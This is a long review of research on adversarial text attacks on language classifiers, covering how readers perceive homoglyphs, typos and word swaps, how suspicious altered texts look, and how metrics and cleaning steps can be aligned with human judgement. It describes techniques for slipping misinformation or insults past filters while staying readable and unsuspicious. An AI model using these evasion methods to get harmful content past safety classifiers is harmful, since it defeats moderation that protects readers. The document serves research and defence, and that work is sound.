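Psychologists use masked priming to study the first moments of word recognition. In the version that Marcet and colleagues used, a row of hash marks appears for half a second, followed by a string of capital letters, the prime, for 50 milliseconds. Lower-case letters then replace the prime, and the participant decides as quickly as possible whether they form a real word. The prime appears too briefly for most people to read consciously. If one prime leads to faster responses than another, it must have helped more in the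 early stages of recognizing the word.

Thirty Spanish speakers saw a prime for a twentieth of a second before recognising a word such as "neutral". They took 593 milliseconds on average when the prime was the same word, 601 when one letter was replaced by a look-alike, as in "NEVTRAL", and 608 when it was replaced by a letter of a different shape, as in "NEZTRAL". The look-alike helped more than the other letter but less than the correct one, so the participants' visual systems had registered some of the difference between U and V even in that short time.

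Words with swapped letters also make good primes. People recognise "judge" faster after "jugde" than after "jupte", where other letters replace the d and the g. In two further experiments with 51 people each, Marcet and colleagues measured an advantage of 10 to 22 milliseconds for swapped letters over replaced ones. The advantage was about the same whether the swapped letters looked alike, such as P and R, or different, such as L and S. This suggests that tolerance for odd shapes is separate from tolerance for wrong order, so homoglyph attacks rely on a different feature of reading from attacks that jumble letters.

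Digits that resemble letters can also stand in for them. Marcet and colleagues summarise earlier work by Perea and colleagues, who found that "M4T3R1AL" primed "MATERIAL" better than a version with digits that do not resemble the letters. Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2013), in *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, got the same result with "484NDON" for "abandon". But resemblance made little difference when they replaced the letters with other letters, as in "HRHNDON".

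Kinoshita and colleagues attribute this to competition between letters. An H suggests the letter H as well as A, whereas a 4 in the middle of a word does not suggest any other letter. They also replaced three of the seven letters in "abandon", while Marcet and colleagues replaced only one letter per word, which may be why look-alike letters still helped in the Marcet study. If competition is the cause, readers should find a symbol from an unfamiliar alphabet easier to read through than a wrong letter, much as they do a digit, though neither team tested this.

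These effects last a few thousandths of a second and involve text that people barely see. They show that recognition can begin from imperfect letters, but they don't show whether someone reading "nevtral" at their own pace would notice the v.

### Looking for errors

Approximate word recognition can interfere with both checking spelling and reading for meaning. In *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, Mirault and Grainger (2021) put words and non-words on road signs in a driving simulation and asked people which were real words. "Hihgway" was harder to reject than "Hifpway". Although participants were looking for false words, the swapped letters still made "Hihgway" seem more like a real word.

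People who are simply reading may not notice altered characters. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit notes that readers are quite often unaware of swapped inner letters, although the swaps slow them down. A reader may therefore look longer at an altered word without knowing why.

Readers may also overlook an alteration that turns one real word into another. *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition* gives the pairs "trailed" and "trialed", and "wardens" and "wanders", in which only the order of the letters differs. A reader who sees "wanders" in place of "wardens" has no misspelling to notice and may take the wrong meaning. A spelling checker would accept both words.

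Proofreading would be the most direct test of how often people miss a changed letter. But results on ordinary misspellings could apply only to homoglyphs that look visibly different from the letters they replace, since proofreaders can't see the change when the two look identical.

### Restoring altered sentences

In two tests, people tried to work out the original wording of text that a program had altered to confuse language models. In the earlier test, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019, *Text Processing Like Humans Do*) gave altered sentences to six university employees and students with native or near-native English. The participants typed what they thought each original sentence was, and the researchers measured the share of characters they got wrong.

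The team chose replacements in three ways. The easiest gave every letter a single accented version, such as ĉ for c. Another used characters whose Unicode names refer to the same letter, including some odd shapes, such as Cyrillic и for i. The hardest used characters whose images were similar pixel by pixel. It could turn an h into a b, and it also changed digits and punctuation.

Accents made almost no difference. Participants restored 75% of the accented sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% of unaltered ones, where they made typing mistakes such as using the wrong quotation marks. They did equally well whether 40% or 80% of the letters had accents.

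With the other two kinds of replacement, errors rose steadily as the share of altered characters went from 20% to 80%. Even at 80%, people got at least 93% of the characters right, but errors in 7% of characters can affect many words. Only about 70% of five-letter words would be free of errors if the errors fell at random (0.93⁵). The rest of the sentence would be intact if the errors were concentrated in a few unreadable words.

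Participants found the pixel-based replacements harder than those based on Unicode names, even though some of the name-based ones looked quite different from the original. Eger and colleagues suggest that people cope well with any variant of the right letter, and that changed digits are especially hard to restore. For example, one of the original sentences says that a shutdown will cut output by about 4,320 cars. If the 2 became unclear, readers couldn't work it out from the rest of the sentence.

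In the same study, programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on fell below 60% of their normal score when 40% of characters had changed. Accents harmed the study's language programs about as much as the stranger replacements did, although people could read the accented text almost perfectly.

In 2020, Eger and Benz published a collection of typos, shuffled letters and other changes to text. They relied on earlier reading research for their view that people could cope with most of these changes, and did not test readers themselves. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) later tested readers on this collection in *BERT-Defense*. They asked 27 online workers to restore sentences that a program had altered in nine ways, along with some clean ones. Each worker saw three solved examples before starting.

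The workers struggled when the program had shuffled all the letters of a word, as Eger and Benz had expected. They coped better with words respelled by sound, such as "dreyvinn" for "driving", and outperformed the team's correction program. Overall, a version of that program designed for these kinds of change did about as well as the workers. The workers also made quite a few mistakes when copying clean sentences, so not every error in the test came from the altered letters.

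Restoring a sentence is also slower and more deliberate than reading it. The workers averaged 44 minutes for about 60 sentences, or roughly 44 seconds each, including typing. At the normal reading speed that Rayner and colleagues measured, a ten-word sentence takes less than three seconds. Someone scrolling social media may give up on a text that a paid worker would eventually decipher.

Relying on context can also lead readers to the wrong words. One heavily altered sentence originally began "china gives us regulators access". A worker restored it as "hain gives us regulators escape to dubai suborder", which is mostly real words but loses the original meaning. With lighter changes, a reader could make a more plausible wrong guess and never notice the mistake.

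### How much change is too much?

The tests do not give a single share of altered characters at which comprehension starts to fall, because the kind of change matters so much:

- With simple accents, people restored text about as well as clean text even when 80% of the letters had changed.
- With the harder replacements, accuracy had begun to fall by the time 40% of characters had changed. Eger and colleagues tested no level between 0% and 20%, so the decline could have started earlier.
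- With swaps inside words, comprehension remained good but reading slowed by 11%. In the example sentence that Rayner and colleagues print, 8 of the 45 letters are out of place, or 18%.

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* shows a homework question with nearly every character altered. The paper describes this version as difficult even for people to read, yet popular language models still answered it correctly. The models may have recognised a well-known textbook question, so this does not prove that they read homoglyphs better than people do.

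Most attacks in the shared task changed far less. MMU_NLP's character scores for news articles were at least 0.97, so it altered no more than about 3% of the characters. If each change fell in a different word, 3% would affect roughly one word in six. SINAI altered at most one token per news article. The articles averaged 605 words, so someone reading 255 words per minute would meet at most one altered word in almost two and a half minutes. Readers should have little trouble understanding such a text, but the experiments do not show how likely they are to notice the change.

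They also do not cover identical homoglyphs in ordinary sentences. Eger and colleagues mention Cyrillic а as an even simpler replacement than their accents, but did not include it. In the 2026 study of homework questions, the researchers used their own judgement to choose homoglyphs that people could read. The view that readers understand homoglyph text without difficulty therefore rests mainly on general reading research and the judges' verdicts in the shared task.

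### What makes a change easier to see

The font matters even within one alphabet. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, gives the example of a lower-case l and a capital I, which look identical in some fonts but not in others. Screens probably matter too, since accents and dots are harder to see on a small or blurred display, but none of the experiments described here compared screens.

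Longer texts could make readers either less or more likely to notice altered characters. In a long text, an attacker has more places to hide one change, and the reader has more context for guessing the word. But if the attacker has to alter many words to fool the classifier, the reader has many chances to spot one.

Knowledge and purpose also affect what people notice. In a survey by Thao and colleagues, people who knew more about computer security were better at recognising all seven kinds of visible imitation. In one of the team's two analyses, people who knew only Japanese did worse than those who had studied other languages. However, the researchers told participants to think about safety, and someone reading the news gets no such prompt.

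Knowing another alphabet may help or hinder someone reading altered text. Someone who reads Russian will recognise и as a letter with an "i" sound, while someone who reads only English may see a backwards N. If a font draws two letters identically, neither reader has an advantage.

These findings may not apply to everyone. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* notes that most research on letter order has involved young adults, and that declining eyesight may change how older people use letter position. Marcet and colleagues recruited only people with no history of reading difficulties, so their results cannot show whether readers with dyslexia would miss more altered letters or find the altered words harder to recover.

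A homoglyph that no sighted reader could detect can still make a word unintelligible to people who use screen readers, programs that speak text aloud. PowerMapper's *Look alike unicode chars Screen reader compatibility* (2025) describes a test of the word "cook" with look-alikes in place of its first three letters. Current versions of NVDA and JAWS, two widely used screen readers for Windows, read it as "Omichron K", while current versions of Apple's VoiceOver said nothing. The test covered only one word at default settings, but it found problems in 98 combinations of screen reader and browser.

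### Beyond the Latin alphabet

Much less is known about altered text in other scripts. Marcet and colleagues cite evidence that the visual similarity of letters also affects word recognition in Korean. Some languages, including Thai, are normally written without spaces between words, so readers have fewer clues to where a word begins. *Reading without spaces* reports that two earlier studies of spacing and swapped letters contradicted each other.

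Results from English may not carry over to other languages, such as Arabic. The letters ب, ت and ث (b, t and th) have the same basic shape and differ only in their dots. A missing or added dot can produce a different letter, whereas an English reader can usually ignore a stray dot over an e. The order of consonants also carries a lot of meaning in Arabic. The root k-t-b has to do with writing and k-b-t with suppressing, so a reader who tolerated the swap could end up with the wrong word.

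Arabic letters also change shape depending on their neighbours, and this affects which substitutions people can see. Unicode has separate codes for the Arabic and Persian forms of the letter yeh. The two look the same at the beginning or in the middle of a word, but at the end the Arabic form normally has two dots and the Persian form has none.

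## Do readers become suspicious even when the meaning survives?

A reader can understand an altered message and still not trust it. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, give the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails that have to look plausible. Security courses teach people to watch for errors and other signs of poor writing in such emails. Someone who has taken such a course will probably delete a message that begins "Your acccount is locked", even though the extra c does not obscure its meaning.

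People need to see the original to judge whether an altered text has kept its meaning. But readers normally see only the altered version, so a test of suspicion should show one text at a time and ask whether anyone has tampered with it. The 2024 shared task did neither, so its judgements are not evidence about suspicion.

### Does altered text have to look natural?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that attackers often don't need to hide their changes from readers. Someone who wants to get an insult past a filter needs the message to get through and still offend, and odd spelling need not prevent either. They compare two altered versions of an offensive sentence. One has a space inside a swear word, as real users might write it, and looks messy but is just as offensive as the original. The other comes from a word-swapping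 program, which replaced "toaster" with "wassailer" and lost the original meaning.

Chen and colleagues therefore care most that an attack changes the classifier's decision, preserves the harmful meaning and needs few queries. They rank small edits, good grammar and fluency second. They also complain that most researchers test attacks on tasks such as classifying film reviews, which have little to do with security.

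Dyrmishi and colleagues take the opposite view for any system whose texts people will read. Awkward text may fool the classifier, but it will have little effect on readers who suspect that a computer produced it. Their example is a fake news story in which a program inserted the name "Donald Hobo". The dispute has continued since, and *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* still requires that the changes be hard for people to notice.

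The two views fit different uses. An insult hurts its target even if the spelling is strange, but a phishing email, a fake review or a false news story works only if the reader believes it. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news should get a better response if they read naturally. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that human judgement is unnecessary when an attack targets a system that does not affect people.

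The shared task was about misinformation, so by either standard its texts would benefit from looking natural. Chen and colleagues' order of priorities still makes some sense there, because readers never see a text that the filter blocks, however fluent it is.

### Reviews with swapped words

Until 2023 there was little evidence about how suspicious altered text looks to readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 15 papers that introduced attacks and found that only six tested both validity and naturalness with people. Five of those six used fewer than ten participants.

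In one survey, each participant read five altered and five original reviews of at most 50 words, one at a time, and said whether a person had written each one or a computer had altered it. Participants called 60.33% of the altered reviews computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals.

Attacks that preserved the reviewer's opinion did not reliably arouse less suspicion. The table shows five of the nine attacks, with the share of altered reviews that participants still labelled correctly as positive or negative. FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack.

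| Attack | Opinion labelled correctly | Called computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |

Readers got the opinion wrong in almost half of the reviews altered by BAE, yet suspected them less often than Kuleshov's, which they nearly always understood. Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two measures is only 0.09. Reviews with more changed words aroused more suspicion, but participants labelled their opinion about as accurately as in reviews with fewer changes.

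Suspicion was much more closely related to how clear participants found a review. They rated clarity from 1 to 4 without seeing the original. They suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews that they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the rate for originals. Much of the suspicion in this survey may therefore have come from text that people could not understand. However, the same person gave both answers, so a reader who already suspected a computer may have rated the text as less clear. A very clear review may also differ in meaning from the original.

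Suspicious readers often could not tell which words had changed. Participants who called a review computer-altered then marked the words they thought the program had replaced, and they found 45.28% of the words it had actually replaced. Participants who believed a review was genuine were not asked to mark words. Counting their reviews as zero words found gives an overall figure of about 27% (0.6033 × 0.4528).

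In another part of the survey, the researchers told participants how many words had changed and asked them to pick exactly that many. Even with this help, participants found only 52.38% of the changed words. Random choices would have found less than 20%, because the programs changed at most 40% of the words and the researchers chose an even spread of smaller and larger changes.

### Degrees of suspicion

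Tonni and colleagues asked people to rate each sentence from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it), with 3 for uncertain. This scale can record slight doubt separately from certainty, which a yes-or-no question cannot.

The sentences came from film reviews and averaged 21 words. GeneticAttack, TextFooler and BAE replaced words, with BAE using a language model to suggest replacements. The fourth attack made typos in up to half of the words by swapping, deleting or adding letters or by imitating keyboard slips. Online workers saw one sentence at a time and never two versions of the same sentence. They knew that a program had altered some of the sentences, but not how many.

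Tonni and colleagues report 3,715 annotations. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and one person rated each of the others. The averages in the table cover 3,015 scores, apparently one per sentence.

| Sentences | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| GeneticAttack | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Typos | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
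| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |
| All altered sentences | 2.42 | 27% | 71% |

Every average is below 3, so people leaned towards judging even the altered sentences genuine. Sentences altered by GeneticAttack and TextFooler looked slightly more suspicious than the originals, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The typos and BAE's word swaps looked clearly more suspicious, and did not differ significantly from each other. Whether a program changes characters or whole words therefore does not by itself determine how suspicious the result looks.

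On average, people found the typos more suspicious than TextFooler's word swaps, which is a little surprising. Morris and colleagues had expected that a text with only a few misspellings might pass as unmodified. Tonni and colleagues give an example in which a typo turns "graced" into "gaced", which a reader could easily take for carelessness. In the same sentence, TextFooler turned "american teen comedies" into "usa childish comedies", which looks much odder. One reason for the result may be that the typo program could alter up to half of the words, and readers may forgive one slip more easily than several.

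The share of sentences that count as suspicious depends on the cut-off rating. People suspected 27% of the altered sentences if only ratings of 4 and 5 count, and 71% if every rating above 1 counts. Tonni and colleagues see the higher figure as closer to the 60.33% in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. But with the looser cut-off, 61% of the originals also count as suspicious, compared with 21.43% in that survey. With either cut-off, the share is only ten percentage points higher for altered sentences than for originals. The gap was 39 points in the earlier survey and about as wide in the real-or-altered test by Morris and colleagues.

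Several differences between the studies could explain this. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included many heavily altered texts, told participants that the program replaced words, and asked about grammar and clarity before suspicion, which may have made people read more critically. The studies' results for individual attacks also conflict. BAE aroused less suspicion than TextFooler in the survey but more in the ratings, and Tonni and colleagues do not know why.

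### How far raters agreed

People often disagreed about the same sentence. The three raters gave identical scores to only 43 of the 315 sentences that they shared. Tonni and colleagues measure disagreement by how far the ratings lie from the middle one, on average. With three raters, this simplifies to

δ = (highest rating − lowest rating) / 3.

Disagreement between raters, δ, runs from 0 for full agreement to a maximum of 1.33. Ratings of 1, 2 and 4, for example, give δ = 1. The average was 0.61, ranging from 0.50 for originals to 0.71 for BAE. Three native English speakers who rated a separate sample of 75 sentences disagreed about as much, at 0.65, so carelessness among the online workers probably didn't cause the disagreement.

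The raters agreed only a little better than chance. Their average disagreement was 0.61, compared with about 0.70 if three people had picked ratings at random in the proportions found in the whole sample. This comparison is more useful than one with the maximum, which is more than twice 0.61. Averages over hundreds of sentences can still reveal differences between attacks, but a single person's rating is weak evidence about a single sentence.

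Some of the disagreement may come from the original texts, which are not always in plain English. One original review describes an audience "yawning with admiration". The language model GPT-4 gave this sentence a suspicion score of 4 because yawning and admiration did not seem to fit together. A human rater could easily miss the joke too.

### Telling raters to expect alterations

In the main survey, four out of five sentences contained alterations, but the raters did not know this and may have expected about half. Tonni and colleagues ran a smaller survey of 750 sentences and told people that most were computer-altered. The average rating for altered sentences rose from 2.42 to 2.64. The average for originals rose more, from 2.05 to 2.42.

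The information made people more suspicious overall without helping them tell altered sentences from originals. The gap between the two shrank from 0.37 to 0.22, but the second survey included only about 150 originals, so the narrowing could be due to chance. The order of the attacks stayed the same. When Tonni and colleagues falsely told another group that most sentences were genuine, people became slightly less suspicious.

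Absolute rates of suspicion therefore cannot be compared between studies that gave people different instructions. The difference in suspicion between altered and unaltered text within the same study is a better guide, though it may also change with the instructions. Outside the laboratory, a warning about fake messages might similarly make people distrust genuine ones.

### Predicting suspicion

Scores that compare an altered text with its original barely predict how suspicious it looks. Tonni and colleagues found correlations with suspicion of −0.14 for BLEURT and −0.09 for BERTScore, where −1 would be a perfect link between similarity and lack of suspicion. This makes sense, because the raters never saw the originals that these scores depend on.

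Perplexity can be computed without the original text, but it may not work either. Chen and colleagues found that their simple alterations introduced more grammatical errors than other attacks, yet received better fluency scores from a language model. They suspect that the model was trained on so much informal online writing that it scored messy text as normal.

Tonni and colleagues also trained a model to predict the ratings directly. It combined the text with 322 numerical features, including the share of changed words, grammar checks and a suspicion score from GPT-4. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with people's ratings, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation in the ratings (0.515² = 0.27). The best version that used the text alone had a correlation of 0.396. Since people agreed so little with each other, no model could have predicted their ratings closely.

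### Misspellings that people really make

A typo might look more natural if a person once made it. *Perturbations in the Wild* collected misspellings from social media, Wikipedia discussions, news comments and search queries, then tested whether comments altered with these misspellings looked more human than comments altered by TextBugger, a program that imitates typos.

Participants saw an original toxic comment with one altered version of each kind. They chose the version that a person was more likely to have written and, in a separate task, the one that better preserved the meaning. They could also answer that they were unable to decide. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means that everyone chose the collected misspellings, the results were:

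| Participants | More likely human-written | Better preserved the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Professional annotators | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Each figure seems to be based on only about 50 judgements, but the preference is statistically significant in all four cases.

Participants explained that they preferred misspellings that looked like genuine slips or kept the sound of the word, such as "faiilure" rather than "faioure". They disliked typos that produced a different word, as when TextBugger turned "dumb" into "dub". Some relied on what they had seen on Reddit or YouTube, or searched Reddit to check whether people used a particular spelling.

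Readers' suspicion seems to depend on how familiar a misspelling is, as well as how legible it is. TextBugger's typos were often unfamiliar. Only 7.1% of its misspellings of offensive words appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments, compared with 55.7% of the misspellings collected from people.

Participants compared the collected misspellings only with another altered text, so these results do not show that the misspellings look natural in absolute terms. Some misspellings also add meaning. "DemocRATs", for example, looks like something a person would write, but it turns a neutral word into an insult. The comparison also used toxic comments, where readers expect rough spelling, and the same misspellings could look much more suspicious in a letter from a bank.

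### From typos to look-alike letters

Visible typos can preserve meaning and still arouse suspicion, but the evidence for these two effects comes from different studies. Chen and colleagues asked people to judge whether altered texts kept their harmful meaning, on a scale where 2 is the best score. On product reviews, DeepWordBug's typos scored 2.00, while BERT-ATTACK's word swaps scored 0.45. On toxic comments, the typos scored lower, at 1.45 or 1.03 depending on the program's settings, but still far above BERT-ATTACK's 0.35. Tonni and colleagues found that typos raised suspicion, but they used a different typo program and did not ask raters about meaning.

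We can't tell from these studies how suspicious people would be of look-alike letters from other alphabets or of invisible characters. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only changes to words, and Tonni and colleagues' character-level attack made ordinary typos. Participants in the study of real misspellings saw a few digits in place of letters, such as "mor0ns", and some accepted them because they had seen such spellings online. They saw no attacks based on accents or look-alike letters.

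Identical homoglyphs and correctly displayed invisible characters give the reader no new reason for suspicion. But readers would probably still suspect some of these texts, since people in the two studies called 17% to 21% of unaltered reviews computer-altered. Any future test of such characters would need to include the original texts for comparison.

It is harder to predict whether near matches will make readers suspicious. People may notice them less often than typos, but those who do will find them harder to excuse, because a missing letter can be put down to haste and a Greek epsilon in an English word looks deliberate. Such characters also seem to be rare in ordinary writing. Of the misspellings made by a program that adds accents to letters, only 0.13% appeared in the collection of news comments. Since SINAI did not check how closely its homoglyphs matched the original letters, some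 of its texts that kept their meaning for the judges might still have made an ordinary reader suspicious.

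## Can an automatic score be made to agree with readers?

An automatic score can be made to agree partly with readers. Cleaning a text before scoring it removes much of the error caused by look-alike letters, and separate checks can catch some changed facts. But readers judge separately what a text means, how legible it is and how suspicious it looks, and no single number can match all three judgements.

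The claim "NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope into orbit in 1990." can show what each repair does. Suppose someone changes one character in it, in one of three ways:

- The homoglyph claim has a Cyrillic а in "launched".
- The typo claim has "lsunched", a slip to the neighbouring key.
- The wrong-year claim has 1991.

Each version is one edit from the original, so all three have a character score of 0.983. Readers who compared them with the original would say that only the wrong-year claim has a different meaning, but readers who saw each version alone would probably find only the typo odd.

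### Shared character sequences

chrF, a score from machine translation research, measures how many short character sequences two texts share. For each length n from 1 to 6, let Pₙ be the share of the altered text's sequences that also occur in the original, and Rₙ the share of the original's sequences that also occur in the altered text. P and R are the averages over the six lengths, and

chrF = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

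Researchers usually set β to 2, which gives R more weight. A misspelled word keeps many of its short character sequences, so it gets partial credit. BLEU gives it none, because it counts only exact matches of whole words. METEOR, another translation score, also matches word stems and synonyms, but most typos don't match in either way.

In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) compared the three scores with human judgement. They took 900 French sentences in which a program had replaced one to three words. The replacement could be any word, a word with a similar embedding, or the same word with letters swapped. Two people rated how close each altered sentence was in meaning to the original, from 0 to 5, and a third settled disagreements. People also rated 1,200 pairs of English translations, each made up of a correct translation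 and one produced by a program. The table shows how well the scores correlated with the ratings.

| Score | Altered French sentences | English translations | French sentences with swapped letters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.586 | 0.497 | 0.383 |
| METEOR | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.319 |
| BLEU | 0.415 | 0.357 | 0.274 |

chrF came first in every column, though its lead over METEOR on English translations could be due to chance. Its best overall result still explains only about a third of the variation in the ratings (0.586² = 0.34), and it did much worse on swapped letters than on replaced words. The rating scale may also have helped it a little. The top grade required two well-formed sentences, so a typo could cost a sentence a point even if the meaning was intact.

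chrF is especially harsh on short texts, where one changed letter affects a large share of the sequences. "C'était en Juillet 1969" ("It was in July 1969") scored only 0.54 after two swaps, "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which most French readers could surely understand. Of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% scored above 0.78, so a cut-off at that level would reject this sentence.

The three claims show a more serious problem, because chrF rates the only false one as the closest to the original. The standard program ignores spaces, which leaves 51 characters and 46 sequences of six. The Cyrillic а falls in six of those sequences, so 40 of the 46 (0.87) still match. Averaged over sequence lengths from one to six, the homoglyph claim scores 0.93. The typo is in the same place, so that claim gets the same score. The wrong-year claim scores 0.96 because its changed digit is the second-to-last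 character and falls in fewer sequences.

Ignoring spaces also gives "A d v e r sar ial" a perfect score of 1, although the judges in the 2024 shared task often marked texts with split words as making no sense.

### Cleaning the text before scoring

A program can undo many character-level changes before it compares two texts. The Unicode Consortium's table for detecting look-alike names links each character to a representative of the characters it resembles. The table has about 6,565 entries, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

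A program uses the table to turn a text into what the standard calls a skeleton. It puts the characters in the order they appear on the screen, separates accents from their letters, removes characters that normally print nothing, and replaces each remaining character with its representative. Two texts count as confusable if they have the same skeleton.

The homoglyph claim has the same skeleton as the original, so its chrF score rises from 0.93 to 1. The other two scores stay the same. Using skeletons also raises the character score of "123" followed by 97 invisible non-joiners from 0.03 to 1.

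But different words can have the same skeleton. The table turns m into rn, so "modem" and "modern" match. Removing the non-joiner from Persian text makes the words for "names of" and "a letter" identical. The Unicode Consortium accepts that its test is sometimes too inclusive, because the test treats resemblance as all or nothing. Measuring how closely each pair of characters matches would take more computing and more detailed data.

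Skeletons also make poor input for BLEURT or any other language model. The table turns the digit 1 into the letter l even in ordinary text, so the model would receive "1991" as "l99l". Cleaning text for a language model requires a table that leaves ordinary letters and digits unchanged. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated text, uses such a table for Cyrillic, Greek and stylised Latin characters. Its program then strips accents and invisible characters and merges repeated spaces. Stripping accents does little harm in English, but in Spanish it turns "papá" (dad) into "papa" (potato).

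The order of the steps can matter too. paultendo found 31 characters that the look-alike table and one form of Unicode normalisation convert differently. For example, the table converts the old long s, ſ, to f because they look alike, while normalisation converts it to s.

Researchers can change the model inside the metric instead of cleaning the text. Vu and colleagues showed that BERTScore is more stable on noisy text when it uses character-level embeddings from a model's first layer, but this does not help with changed facts.

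In *BitAbuse*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well programs could restore altered text from real attacks. They collected phishing emails people had reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud between 2017 and 2022, and worked out the intended words by hand. They also made artificial examples by replacing characters in sentences from the same emails. The table shows the share of words each method got right.

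| Method | Real alterations | Artificial alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike table | 55% | 34% |
| Character recognition | 65% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 50% |
| Spelling checker | 89% | 71% |
| Character-level model trained on these emails | 99.8% | 95% |

This measure counts a word only if it is in the right position, so one missing word can make every later word in the sentence count as wrong. That probably lowered the score of GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. On a measure that ignores word order, GPT-4o mini scored 0.90 on the real alterations, slightly above the spelling checker's 0.87. The trained model's near-perfect result may not hold for other kinds of text, because its training and test sentences came from the same collection.

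Spelling correction would turn "lsunched" back into "launched" and raise the typo claim's score to 1. But a spelling checker would miss a change from one real word to another, such as "wardens" to "wanders". It may also change an unusual surname into a different word.

### Comparing pictures of the text

People read shapes rather than character codes, so a program can draw both texts and compare the images. The homoglyph claim then matches the original exactly if the font draws the two letters identically. The typo and the wrong year each change the shape of one character, and comparing pixels does not reveal which change matters more.

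The program can also read the drawn text back with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images into text, and score the result. If the OCR is accurate, it turns the Cyrillic а into a Latin one and leaves the other two changes in place. The table shows the result of each repair for the three claims, assuming that the spelling checker doesn't change the names.

| Measure | Homoglyph claim | Typo claim | Wrong-year claim |
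|---|---|---|---|
| chrF on the raw text | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| chrF after merging look-alikes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| chrF after merging look-alikes and correcting spelling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Image comparison | Identical | One letter differs | One digit differs |
| chrF after accurate OCR | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Would a reader say it means the same? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would a reader find it odd? | No | Probably | No |

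The score ranks the claims by meaning only when look-alike characters are merged and spelling is also corrected. Even then, the false claim scores just 0.04 below the others, and the gap would shrink in a longer text.

OCR also makes mistakes that people do not. The OCR program in *BitAbuse* examined one character at a time and turned "have started" into "hqva stqrtad". In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) found that a few small accent marks could seriously mislead models that work from images of text. They asked 200 people to judge whether short sentences with such marks were toxic. On the six sentences that a model had got wrong, between 94% and 99% of people were right.

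Larger models that process both images and text have similar trouble. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that they read clean text almost perfectly but did much worse on writing that had been cut up or overlaid, which people could still read. A low score from an image-based comparison may therefore reflect a fault in the model rather than an illegible text.

### Learning from readers' ratings

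Training a model on people's judgements is a more direct way to predict legibility. Seth and colleagues showed online workers two altered versions of the same word, without the original, and asked which was more legible. Workers could also answer that both were legible, or neither. The resulting dataset, LEGIT, contains about 30,000 judgements. Three people judged each pair in the test set, and at least two of them agreed on 93% of the pairs.

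The best model started from an OCR system and received an image of the altered word beside the original. It reached an F1 of 0.91 at identifying legible words, compared with 0.68 for labelling every word legible. When shown two versions of a word, it picked the one that people found more legible 86% of the time. A plain pixel comparison, which used the human judgements only to set a cut-off, reached an F1 of 0.85. The gap was wider for words with more than 40% of their letters replaced, where the trained model scored 0.73 and the pixel comparison 0.58.

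ByT5, which processes text as bytes, reached 0.89 without any images. Seth and colleagues suggest that its training text included look-alike spellings. The model did less well at choosing the more legible of two versions, and was right 76% to 77% of the time.

The LEGIT model has a narrow scope. The workers saw single words of 4 to 14 letters, so the data do not show how much a sentence would have helped them. Seth and colleagues therefore treat the model's estimates as a lower limit on legibility in context. The alterations only replaced individual letters and did not include split words, missing letters or swapped letters.

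A legible word can also be the wrong word. Seth and colleagues excluded three-letter words because a change such as "man" to "ban" produces a readable word that hides the original. Changing 1990 to 1991 causes the same problem, since both years are equally legible. A model of suspicion like the one Tonni and colleagues trained would also have no basis for penalizing the wrong year.

### Catching changed facts

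Changed facts need a different kind of check, such as a model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the original and altered texts each follow from the other, they should mean the same. Vu and colleagues write that metrics' weakness on changed facts still needs study, and point to a 2022 metric by Chen and Eger built on inference models.

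Such a check could catch the antonyms that *From Insight to Exploit* warns BERTScore can miss. But odd characters can also cause errors in inference models, as invisible ones did in the 2021 example of two contradictory sentences, so the text has to be cleaned before the check.

A simpler program lists the names and numbers in both texts and flags any difference. It would catch the wrong year however long the text is. It would also raise false alarms when "twenty" replaces "20", and it might treat the digits in "he110" as a number. It would miss a change from "professional athlete" to "professional maid", or a "not" added to a claim.

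Some failed texts contain no contradiction for either check to detect. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports that 63% of TextTrojaners' judged texts in the shared task changed the meaning and 30% made no sense. A nonsensical sentence may neither contradict the original nor follow from it, so a check that detects only contradictions would accept it.

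### Language models as judges

A large language model can, in principle, assess spelling, facts and context together. If it detects the Cyrillic homoglyph, it could accept that and the typo but still reject the wrong year.

In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether 150 altered texts meant the same as the originals. On this sample, the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa was 0.68 between the model and one person, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two people.

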